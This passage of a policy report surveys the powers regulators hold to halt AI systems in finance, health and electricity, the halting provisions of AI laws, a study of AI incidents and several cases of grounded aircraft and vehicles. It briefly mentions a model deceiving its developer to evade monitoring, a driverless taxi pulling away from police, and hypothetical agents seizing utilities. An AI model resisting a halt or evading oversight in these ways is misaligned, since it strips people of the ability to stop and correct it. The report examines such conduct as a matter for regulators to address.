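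Other health officials have partial powers over such software. The health department's technology policy office certifies records software and can suspend a certification if the product may pose a serious risk to public health or safety. A suspension would hurt the vendor, because hospitals need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments, but hospitals could keep running the product. The agency that runs Medicare can act against a hospital that puts patients in *immediate jeopardy*. The hospital normally has 23 days to remove the danger or lose its Medicare funding, and few hospitals could survive that loss. A hospital that traced the danger to its scheduling agent would surely turn the agent off, but inspectors would have to find immediate jeopardy at each hospital separately.

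Unlike these regulators, the Department of Veterans Affairs could order about 170 medical centres to stop using a product, because it owns and runs them. The Pentagon did much the same with Claude.

### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | Speed | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC Level 3 alert | A serious risk to the grid | Grid companies, which must reply but need not act | Days or longer, after a board vote | Nothing by itself |
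| NERC standard approved by FERC | A risk to reliability | Grid companies, and soon perhaps large data centres | Months to years | Some uses of AI inside a utility |
| Energy Department order, section 202(c) | An electricity emergency | Power companies and owners of backup generators | A day or so | A data centre's use of grid power, but not its computing |
| Grid security order, section 215A | An attack or storm that endangers the grid | NERC and the owners, operators and users of critical grid infrastructure | Potentially hours, once the President declares an emergency | Compromised software at utilities |
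| SEC trading suspension | The public interest and investor protection | Everyone trading the security | Immediate | Trading |
| SEC emergency order | A major market disturbance, or the threat of one | Firms and people in the securities markets | Immediate | Arguably, trading with a named model |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | Everyone trading US shares | Automatic | Trading, while the software keeps running |
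| Market access rule | An order that breaches the broker's limits | The broker | Automatic | The broker's faulty orders |
| Temporary cease-and-desist order | Misconduct likely to damage a bank or its depositors | One bank, and possibly its supplier | On delivery | That bank's use of a model |
| EU suspension under DORA | An unresolved risk at a critical supplier | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Probably months | Their use of the supplier's service |
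| UK direction to a critical third party | A threat to the regulators' objectives | The designated supplier | Untested | The supplier's service to finance |
| FDA order and recall | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | The device's manufacturer or distributor | Immediate for the first order, weeks for a recall | Software that counts as a medical device |
| Medicare termination | Immediate jeopardy to patients | One hospital | Up to 23 days | That hospital's use of a product |

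### One defect in three sectors

Suppose a model provider updates a popular model overnight, and the new version sometimes drops decimal points. The next morning an electric utility uses it to forecast demand, a stockbroker to place trades and a bank to review loan applications. A hospital uses it to calculate doses, schedule operations and draft discharge letters. They all use the model through products bought from different vendors.

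NERC could send the utility an alert, but the utility could ignore it. If bad forecasts left the region short of power, the grid operator could call on its reserves and the Energy Secretary could order more generators to run. These steps would deal with the shortage but leave the model in use. Section 215A wouldn't apply to an honest mistake. The utility's own staff are the most likely to stop the model, if they notice that the forecasts make no sense.

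The stockbroker's automatic checks should reject an offer of $1,250 for a share worth $12.50. If they failed, the exchange would probably pause trading in that share, and the SEC could suspend it. An emergency order against the model itself would require a much larger disturbance than one broker's errors. The bank's supervisor could order the bank to stop using the loan tool, but only after finding that the tool's mistakes endangered the bank or its depositors. A mortgage company without a bank charter would have different regulators.

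FDA could act against the dose calculator as soon as it had good evidence, and its order would be the strongest issued that day. The order wouldn't affect the scheduling agent or the discharge letters. A letter that tells a patient to take 25 milligrams of a drug instead of 2.5 could do as much harm as the calculator, but FDA probably couldn't recall the software that wrote it.

These American orders would probably not go to the model provider, even though it could restore the previous version for everyone at once. Commerce based its June order on a fear of foreign military use, which a missing decimal point wouldn't raise. In Britain, financial regulators could order the provider to withdraw the update from banks if the Treasury had designated the provider, but withdrawing it from hospitals would require a separate order.

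The laws behind these powers don't require the regulators to act together. The SEC must consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the futures regulator before it closes an exchange, unless the emergency makes that impracticable. The Energy Secretary must, where practicable, consult other appropriate agencies before issuing an order under section 215A. But FDA has no duty to tell FERC or the SEC that a dose calculator's fault came from a model that utilities and brokers also use, or to time its order to match theirs. Officials could share this information voluntarily, but an FDA investigator would first have to find out which model the manufacturer had used and then have some reason to check who else was using it.

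The orders would also end at different times. An SEC emergency order would lapse within 30 days even if the provider hadn't fixed the model. The order against the bank could last until its supervisor had finished the case, possibly long after the provider had fixed the model.

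## What AI laws say about stopping a system in use

Sector regulators mostly rely on laws written before modern AI, and few of those laws let them give orders to the company that runs a model. Several governments have since passed laws about AI, but few of these deal with stopping a system already in use.

### Seven binding provisions in forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system or a service built on one. A provision counted if it gave someone the power to order an interruption, or obliged someone to carry one out or make one possible. Rules that only cover suspending an individual user didn't count.

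The seven laws are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others only provide ways to stop a service or a particular use. In California, for example, a company that learns a customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

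The survey covers instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that prohibit a type of output, such as deepfakes. FDA recalls and SEC emergency orders therefore don't appear, so the survey understates what governments can stop. Thirteen of the forty instruments are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would change the proportion to seven out of 28. Britain had no binding AI statute to include as of July 2026.

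Some of the other 33 mention stopping a system but don't require it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies on delaying or withholding dangerous models, but these don't cover stopping a model already in use. Under Microsoft's internal standard, developers must describe how they would return a system to an earlier version and how long the change would take to reach every user, but they don't have to build that ability.

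### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. For the surgical scheduling agent, that would be the software vendor rather than the company that trained the model.

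Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must let the deployer's human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must stop in a safe state, which the Act doesn't define. If an agent is stopped after rescheduling half of a day's operations, a safe state might mean rescheduling the rest, restoring the original dates or leaving everything as it is. Perez points out that no public authority may use this stop function, so an official who wanted the system stopped would need a different provision.

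Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. If a bank suspended a faulty credit-scoring tool, that would not stop other banks from using it. Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system in breach of the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

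Articles 79 to 83 of the EU AI Act give powers to national *market surveillance authorities*, the officials who check that products are safe. If an authority finds that a system is dangerous and breaks the rules, it must tell the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority must act itself. If the EU then finds the authority's action justified, every other member state must restrict the system too. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal breaches such as missing documents.

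These powers extend to running systems because the Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system. A national authority can therefore have a system turned off without using its stop button. But it has to evaluate the system first and normally has to give the company time to respond, so the process suits product investigations much better than emergencies.

Article 93 covers *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. The Commission's AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Perez treats the request as binding.

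The Commission's power to ask for a model's withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act is the closest EU law comes to a single order that could affect every sector, since products in hospitals, banks and utilities may all depend on the same model. The Commission must find the measure necessary and appropriate, but Article 93 doesn't expressly require a formal evaluation first, so on paper it could act within hours. If the company chose to pay the fine instead of complying, the Commission couldn't shut the model down itself. A withdrawal also wouldn't delete existing copies of an open-weight model.

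### Which EU provisions apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were behind schedule. The delay took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before many of those rules were due to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

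| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Stop function (Article 14), provider's duty to correct or disable (Article 20), deployer's duty to suspend (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Market surveillance powers (Articles 79 to 83) | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's power over general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 |

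As of December 2026, the AI Act doesn't yet require any system to have a stop function or any deployer to suspend dangerous systems. National authorities already have their powers, but these depend largely on breaches of the high-risk rules, and most of those rules don't apply yet. Of the Act's main halting provisions, only the Commission's power over models is fully usable.

Some systems may never need a stop function. The high-risk rules will cover systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private bank could install a credit-scoring tool in 2026 and still be using it without a stop function in 2032. This exemption may matter less for products built on language models, because a vendor that keeps replacing the underlying model could find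 it hard to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

The July regulation also moved some enforcement from national authorities to the AI Office. The office is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It would supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, but not a hospital agent that a separate vendor had built on an OpenAI model. National authorities also remain responsible for AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office can take up to four months to say whether it will.

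### Korea, Vietnam and China

Since 2020, Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to request an *emergency shutdown* to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a developer, supplier or user, who must comply unless there is good cause not to. A health minister could therefore ask a hospital to stop using its dose calculator without proving that anyone had broken the law. The power doesn't cover financial harm, such as a model emptying bank accounts, unless people are also in physical danger.

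Korea has many authorities that might halt an AI system, but no lead agency. Two ministers might send conflicting requests, or each might assume the other was dealing with the problem. The science minister can recommend that companies build a shutdown function, but Article 60 doesn't oblige them to, so a company might have no prepared way to carry out an official's shutdown request. Perez doubts that the arrangement could cope with a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The law also funds research into how emergency shutdown might work, which suggests that the government hasn't settled the practical details.

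Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, the most complete of the national instruments surveyed in assigning duties to stop a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agencies can also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail in its duties. In the government portal's unofficial English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), serious incidents include events that only risk significant harm to health, property, cybersecurity or public order, so a defect in a bank's model could qualify as well as one in a hospital's.

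Agencies can also suspend a system if its provider has misstated how risky it is. Systems that were already running have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026). Until those deadlines, the state authority can suspend or terminate any of these systems if it decides the system could cause serious harm. The law applies to foreign companies active in Vietnam, but it would be difficult to enforce against a provider whose staff and servers are all abroad.

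China's rules mainly control information. Under measures from 2023, a company that finds its generative AI producing illegal content must stop the output and correct the model. Regulators can order the service suspended if the company refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Measures on human-like chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, add a duty to limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat. Fines under these measures reach only 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), though officials can also order the service closed.

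An order under either set of measures stops a service, but the same model could keep running inside other products. Several departments share enforcement, each under its own laws. China does have a general system for managing emergencies, and its 2025 national plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidelines that divide AI incidents into four levels of severity and set out steps from prevention to recovery. But it finds that China's current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. In practice, Chinese officials may have more influence over companies than these documents give them.

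### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty.

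California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours.

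Neither law gives the recipient power to halt the model or instructions for handling the report. Lawmakers designed both mainly to make developers more transparent, and California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill that required a shutdown capability. A police officer who took such a call would need authority from another law to order anything. The officer could help by passing the report to someone with the power to act, such as the Commerce Department, but neither law requires that.

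There is no federal equivalent. In September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI, which recommends internal controls and outside audits but doesn't mention halting a system.

### Who decides, who coordinates and who restarts

Most of these laws leave the company to decide whether the conditions for a halt exist. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each signatory judges its own model. Article 26(5) relies on the deployer, which usually can't inspect the model and has to rely on the provider's instructions. A deployer such as a hospital or bank may notice the harm first, but it can't decide whether the system keeps running elsewhere. Letting the company decide can be faster than waiting for an official, but it works badly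 when the company is mistaken or would lose a lot by halting the system. The Korean and Vietnamese powers avoid this problem by letting officials judge the danger.

The EU's duties also link each company only to its direct suppliers and customers. Suppose the update that drops decimal points reaches Europe in late 2028, when the postponed rules apply. A bank suspends its loan tool, a hospital suspends its dose calculator, and each tells its vendor. If a vendor takes corrective action, it must inform its own distributors and customers, but Article 20 doesn't require it to inform the company that supplied the model. The vendors would probably complain to that company anyway. Reports of serious incidents can take two to 15 days to reach the authorities, depending on the harm, and nobody has to confirm that every affected product has stopped.

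The legal duty may move away from the company best able to act. If a vendor puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, the vendor becomes the provider under Article 25. The original company must still cooperate, but mainly to help the vendor show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Perez also found no instrument in force that covers a system's servers, processors or power supply, so these laws don't oblige a cloud company to help with a halt. Perez thinks giving one authority power over all these points wouldn't remove the difficulty, because that authority would still have to contact each company, put the steps in order and check that they had worked.

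None of the forty instruments sets out who may restart a halted system, or on what evidence. Vietnamese agencies can require a reassessment, but the law doesn't expressly make passing it a condition of restarting. China's chatbot measures at least require a company that stops a service over a security threat to keep the relevant records. In the EU, a hospital that suspended its dose calculator under Article 26(5) would have no rule on when to resume using it. It could switch the calculator back on that afternoon because the vendor said the problem was fixed, or leave it off for months because nobody would confirm the fix.

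## How AI and automated systems have actually been stopped

Gaps in the law would matter less if companies and officials stopped harmful AI systems anyway. Perez examined 1,213 incidents in which AI had reportedly caused or nearly caused harm, and found that nobody and nothing had stopped the system in four out of five of them.

### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Perez took the 1,480 incidents listed in May 2026 and set aside 80 for developing the coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents where AI was only incidental. Where the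 models disagreed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance. Those rules settled the remaining doubtful cases against the article's argument.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents in Perez's study, nothing stopped the system. The study didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off duty within days, but the study records no stop. This distinction is hard to apply consistently, since the study does count Uber's suspension of its road tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

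Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, usually by the company responsible | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Built-in cut-offs, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the least common kind of stop. Private organisations, including platforms and cloud providers, were responsible for 110 of the stops, and public bodies for 99. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 because it was producing racist messages. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. The public orders that Perez describes each applied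 to one operator or one kind of product, and none resembles an order to stop using a model in hospitals, banks and utilities at once.

### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

The two models also classified the other 972 incidents by whether anyone could have stopped the system. They rated a stop as possible, at least in principle, in all of them. In 340 incidents, someone had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. The necessary legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 incidents, and the necessary technology in 126.

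American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. When researchers reported that its scores were inaccurate and racially skewed, courts could easily have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. In that case the missing element was technology, because no existing system could have recognised the danger in time.

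The result reverses for agents, with authority missing in only 5 cases and technology in 30. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. Only six involved software agents like the one that schedules operations, too few to conclude that new legal powers would do little to stop them. The database snapshot also predates OpenAI's July incident. Just two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco.

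The count of 506 legal gaps depends heavily on one coding rule. Harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, automatically counted as a legal gap, because Perez thinks the main thing missing is a duty to remove the content. Perez tested reclassifying as technical gaps 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement between the models, which would lower the legal share from 80% to 68%. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases, and treating all of those as technical would lower the share to about 41%. Perez may well be right that platforms need a duty to remove deepfakes, but removing a video is different from halting an AI system, so these cases are weak evidence about who should have the power to order a halt.

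The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60%. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Perez rechecked 24 cases that the models had agreed on, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five.

The database also contains only reported incidents. A hospital that turns off a faulty tool before it hurts anyone is unlikely to appear in it. The finding that nothing stopped 80% of systems is therefore reasonable evidence about publicised harms, but it probably overstates how often harmful AI in general keeps running.

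### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

One of the 58 agency orders grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with a flaw in its automated flight-control software. The software was much simpler than a language model, but the case is unusually complete because regulators halted a whole type of aircraft, required a repair and set conditions for its return to service.

The software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

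China told its airlines to stop flying the Boeing 737 MAX the next day. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, suspended flights in Europe from 19:00 UTC on 12 March as a precaution. The FAA kept saying the aircraft was safe while dozens of countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA issued its own order on 13 March, the last of the main aviation regulators to do so.

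The FAA had been waiting for evidence that the two crashes were connected. According to its review (FAA, 2020), the agency received more satellite tracking data on 11 March and analysed it until the early hours of the 13th. Wreckage examined that day showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS. This did not prove a connection, and in its order the FAA claimed only that similarities between the crashes raised the possibility of a shared cause.

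Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that waiting for detailed data was normal FAA practice, but called the agency's processes "outdated" (CNN, 2023). No other 737 MAX crashed during the wait, but the FAA could not have known that in advance.

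Federal law lets the head of the FAA issue an order that takes effect immediately if an emergency threatens air safety. One such order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), grounded both models for American airlines everywhere and for anyone flying them in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could "complete their soonest planned landing, but may not again takeoff". The FAA could also permit flights without passengers to a storage or repair base. These clauses specified how to stop safely, which the EU's AI Act leaves undefined for AI systems.

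The order had no end date. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their operating certificates, and pilots their licences. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Courts sometimes block an agency's order to stop an activity, as one did with the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling.

### Twenty months of repairs

The FAA identified seven problems with the software, cockpit alerts, pilots' procedures and maintenance. In the original design, a false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the nose rose too far, and to leave pilots enough control to counter it. It also separated some wiring and added or revised eight emergency procedures. More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. To check Boeing's changes,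 the FAA also commissioned a board of experts who had played no part in the aircraft's original approval.

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020 (FAA, 2020), but every American 737 MAX needed the repairs before it could fly again. Airlines also had to test each aircraft's sensors, and pilots had to complete special training. Each country decided for itself about the aircraft on its register. The FAA did not wait for the investigation of the Ethiopian crash to finish, because it was satisfied that the repairs dealt with the danger.

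The FAA moved much faster in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight over Portland, Oregon. It grounded 171 aircraft within hours and let each one fly again after a thorough inspection. The danger was easier to recognise than a software fault, and inspectors could check each aircraft for it.

### Cruise's suspended permits

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

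Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

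Under California regulations, the DMV must suspend a testing permit immediately if public safety requires it. The DMV ordered Cruise to stop driverless operations on the state's roads until the company had corrected the problems that led to its suspension. Police could impound any vehicle that Cruise operated under a suspended permit, and requesting a hearing would not delay the suspension. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver on board, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

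The DMV had the legal power it needed, but the company it regulated held the evidence. The FAA was in a better position in 2019 because it could use satellite data and evidence from the wreckage, and didn't depend on Boeing for either. An official investigating an AI model would often be closer to the DMV's position, since the provider or deployer usually keeps the logs.

### Tesla's recall by software update

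Tesla's Autosteer helps steer the car, but the driver must keep paying attention. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas that were using Autosteer.

NHTSA can't act as quickly as the FAA. It can order a recall only after deciding that a car has a safety defect and giving the manufacturer a chance to respond, and it can't simply forbid owners to drive. In this case it negotiated with Tesla, which disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to a voluntary recall in December 2023, almost 28 months after the investigation began, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023).

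The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and all of them could stay on the road. Tesla sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers' attention. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could lose access to Autosteer, but everyone else could keep using it.

Remote software updates can reach a large fleet efficiently. About 90% of the recalled cars had the update by Tesla's first progress report in May 2024, and almost 99% had it by January 2026, though nearly 24,000 still did not, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

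In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the problem. Part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Updated cars had been involved in at least 20 crashes. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA tested the update with the camera obscured, it found no difference in how the warnings began. A provider's fix for a faulty AI model could also be inadequate, so an official would need to test the new version as well as count how many customers had received it.

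### Registers, licences and regulators

Every airliner has a registration number, so the FAA could tell which aircraft its order covered and who operated them. Tesla could count the cars that had received its update. An AI company's customer accounts are only a partial record of where its systems are used, and nobody keeps a register of copies of open-weight models. The public database of high-risk systems planned under the EU's AI Act will mainly list products, not every bank or hospital that uses them.

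Airlines and pilots can't work legally without the FAA's permission, so the threat of losing it made them likely to obey. Cruise depended on the DMV's permission in the same way. In the United States, nobody needs a licence to provide or use a general-purpose AI model. Hospitals and banks need licences for medicine and banking, but not for AI.

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX without asking another American regulator to act. In California, the DMV shared jurisdiction over driverless taxis with the state's utilities commission, according to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but it could suspend its own permits without waiting for the commission. No single regulator has comparable authority over a general-purpose model used in finance, health and electricity.

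National and European regulators, acting separately, grounded the 737 MAX worldwide over three days. If they had all waited for the FAA, the aircraft would have kept flying for longer. This is good evidence that separate authorities can halt a dangerous product quickly, and that having several protects against one being slow. But those regulators all did the same job and knew they were dealing with the same aircraft, whereas regulators in different sectors may not know they are dealing with the same AI model.

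## Cyber incident response as a model for a national AI emergency

Cybersecurity officials often have to deal with the same software flaw in thousands of organisations at once. If attackers find it, hospitals, banks and utilities may all have to act that day, and no single regulator covers them all. Since 2016 the United States has had a written plan for coordinating the response. The country has no comparable plan for AI, but officials could adapt this one, and parts of it would already apply if an AI agent broke into computers.

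### Three lead agencies and a coordination group

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41, divides the response to a serious incident among three lead agencies. The FBI investigates and works out who is responsible. The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect their systems and looks for other organisations with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. A company under attack still manages its own recovery.

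For a significant incident, these agencies work together in a *Cyber Unified Coordination Group*. White House committees can form one, and so can any two agencies that regularly take part in federal cyber planning. The group can include companies, state officials and foreign governments. Each agency keeps its own authority and command, so the group has no powers that its members lack.

The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gives the group a member for each affected sector: the Energy Department for energy, the Treasury for finance and the health department for hospitals. The FDA would take part through the health department, but FERC and the SEC have no assigned seat and would need an invitation.

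PPD-41 fills one gap in the sector laws by requiring the first federal agency that learns of a cyber incident to rapidly notify the other relevant agencies. If FDA investigators treated a fault in a dose calculator as a cyber incident, they would have to warn the officials responsible for banks and utilities that might be using the same model.

An official scale grades cyber incidents from 0 to 5, and those at level 3 or above count as significant. The AI examples below are only illustrations.

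| Level | Expected effect on public safety, security or the economy | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None, or the report is unconfirmed | One user complains of strange answers |
| 1, low | Unlikely | An agent misplaces a few appointments at one hospital |
| 2, medium | Possible | The same fault appears at several hospitals |
| 3, high | A demonstrable effect is likely | A faulty update corrupts doses and bank records |
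| 4, severe | A significant effect is likely | An agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including utilities |
| 5, emergency | An imminent threat to lives, government stability or essential services on a wide scale | Agents take over water and power systems |

PPD-41 also called for a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which Homeland Security published in December 2016. The plan explains who does what but doesn't give instructions for particular emergencies. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a draft revision in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. No final version appears to have replaced the original, which is older than both CISA and today's language models.

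PPD-41 seems to remain in force, although some of the offices it relies on have changed. CISA took over Homeland Security's part in 2018. The White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator that year, and Congress created a National Cyber Director in 2021. In August 2025 the intelligence director announced plans to merge the centre responsible for cyber intelligence into another part of the director's office.

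### Contact with companies, and CISA's lost staff

Officials reach many companies through *information sharing and analysis centres*, organisations that pass warnings among firms in one sector. Finance, health and electricity each have one, and NERC runs the one for electricity. Membership is usually voluntary, and a centre can't order its members to do anything. The finance centre's contact list shows whom to call at a bank, but probably not which AI models the bank uses.

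The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It expired in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only temporarily. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul is blocking a long-term renewal unless it includes a provision on free speech. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

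Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that existing members were sharing about as much as before, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. He thinks the law's definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks.

A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. One expert quoted by Poireault (2026) estimates the law will cover about 316,000 organisations, and CISA will be able to subpoena those that don't report. But the duty begins only once CISA publishes its final rule. The agency missed deadlines for the rule in October 2025 and May 2026, and in late September it hadn't confirmed that it would meet the next one, at the end of the month.

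CISA had also lost nearly 1,000 staff, about a third of its total, by mid-2025, according to a letter from House Democrats published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* puts the remaining workforce at about 2,200, compared with an authorised 3,400.

The administration's budget has since proposed cutting as much as $707 million and up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). But in June the Homeland Security secretary said he wanted to hire about 600 people, and by September roughly 250 had tentative offers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In its new four-year strategy, CISA promises closer partnerships with industry, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026).

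The government's partnerships with infrastructure companies also need rebuilding. In March 2025 Homeland Security abolished its main framework for private talks with these companies, and in September 2026 CISA was still reviewing industry groups' applications to join a replacement, ANCHOR-CI. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told Cybersecurity Dive that organising by sector might not be the best way to deal with risks that cross sectors. He cited the information technology council, which had taken in so many kinds of company that it became the "everything council". An AI emergency would cross sectors, so the new framework could help if CISA has the staff to run it.

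### Directives that bind only civilian agencies

CISA can issue an *emergency directive* ordering federal civilian agencies to act at once if it knows of or reasonably suspects a substantial threat to their information security. In January 2024, for example, it gave them about two days to disconnect remote-access products made by Ivanti. The power covers systems that contractors run for those agencies, but not military or intelligence systems or private companies' own systems.

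CISA could make about a hundred agencies stop using a specific AI model that was leaking their data. It could only advise a hospital or bank to do the same. It probably could not make agencies stop using a model that miscalculated benefit payments without endangering security.

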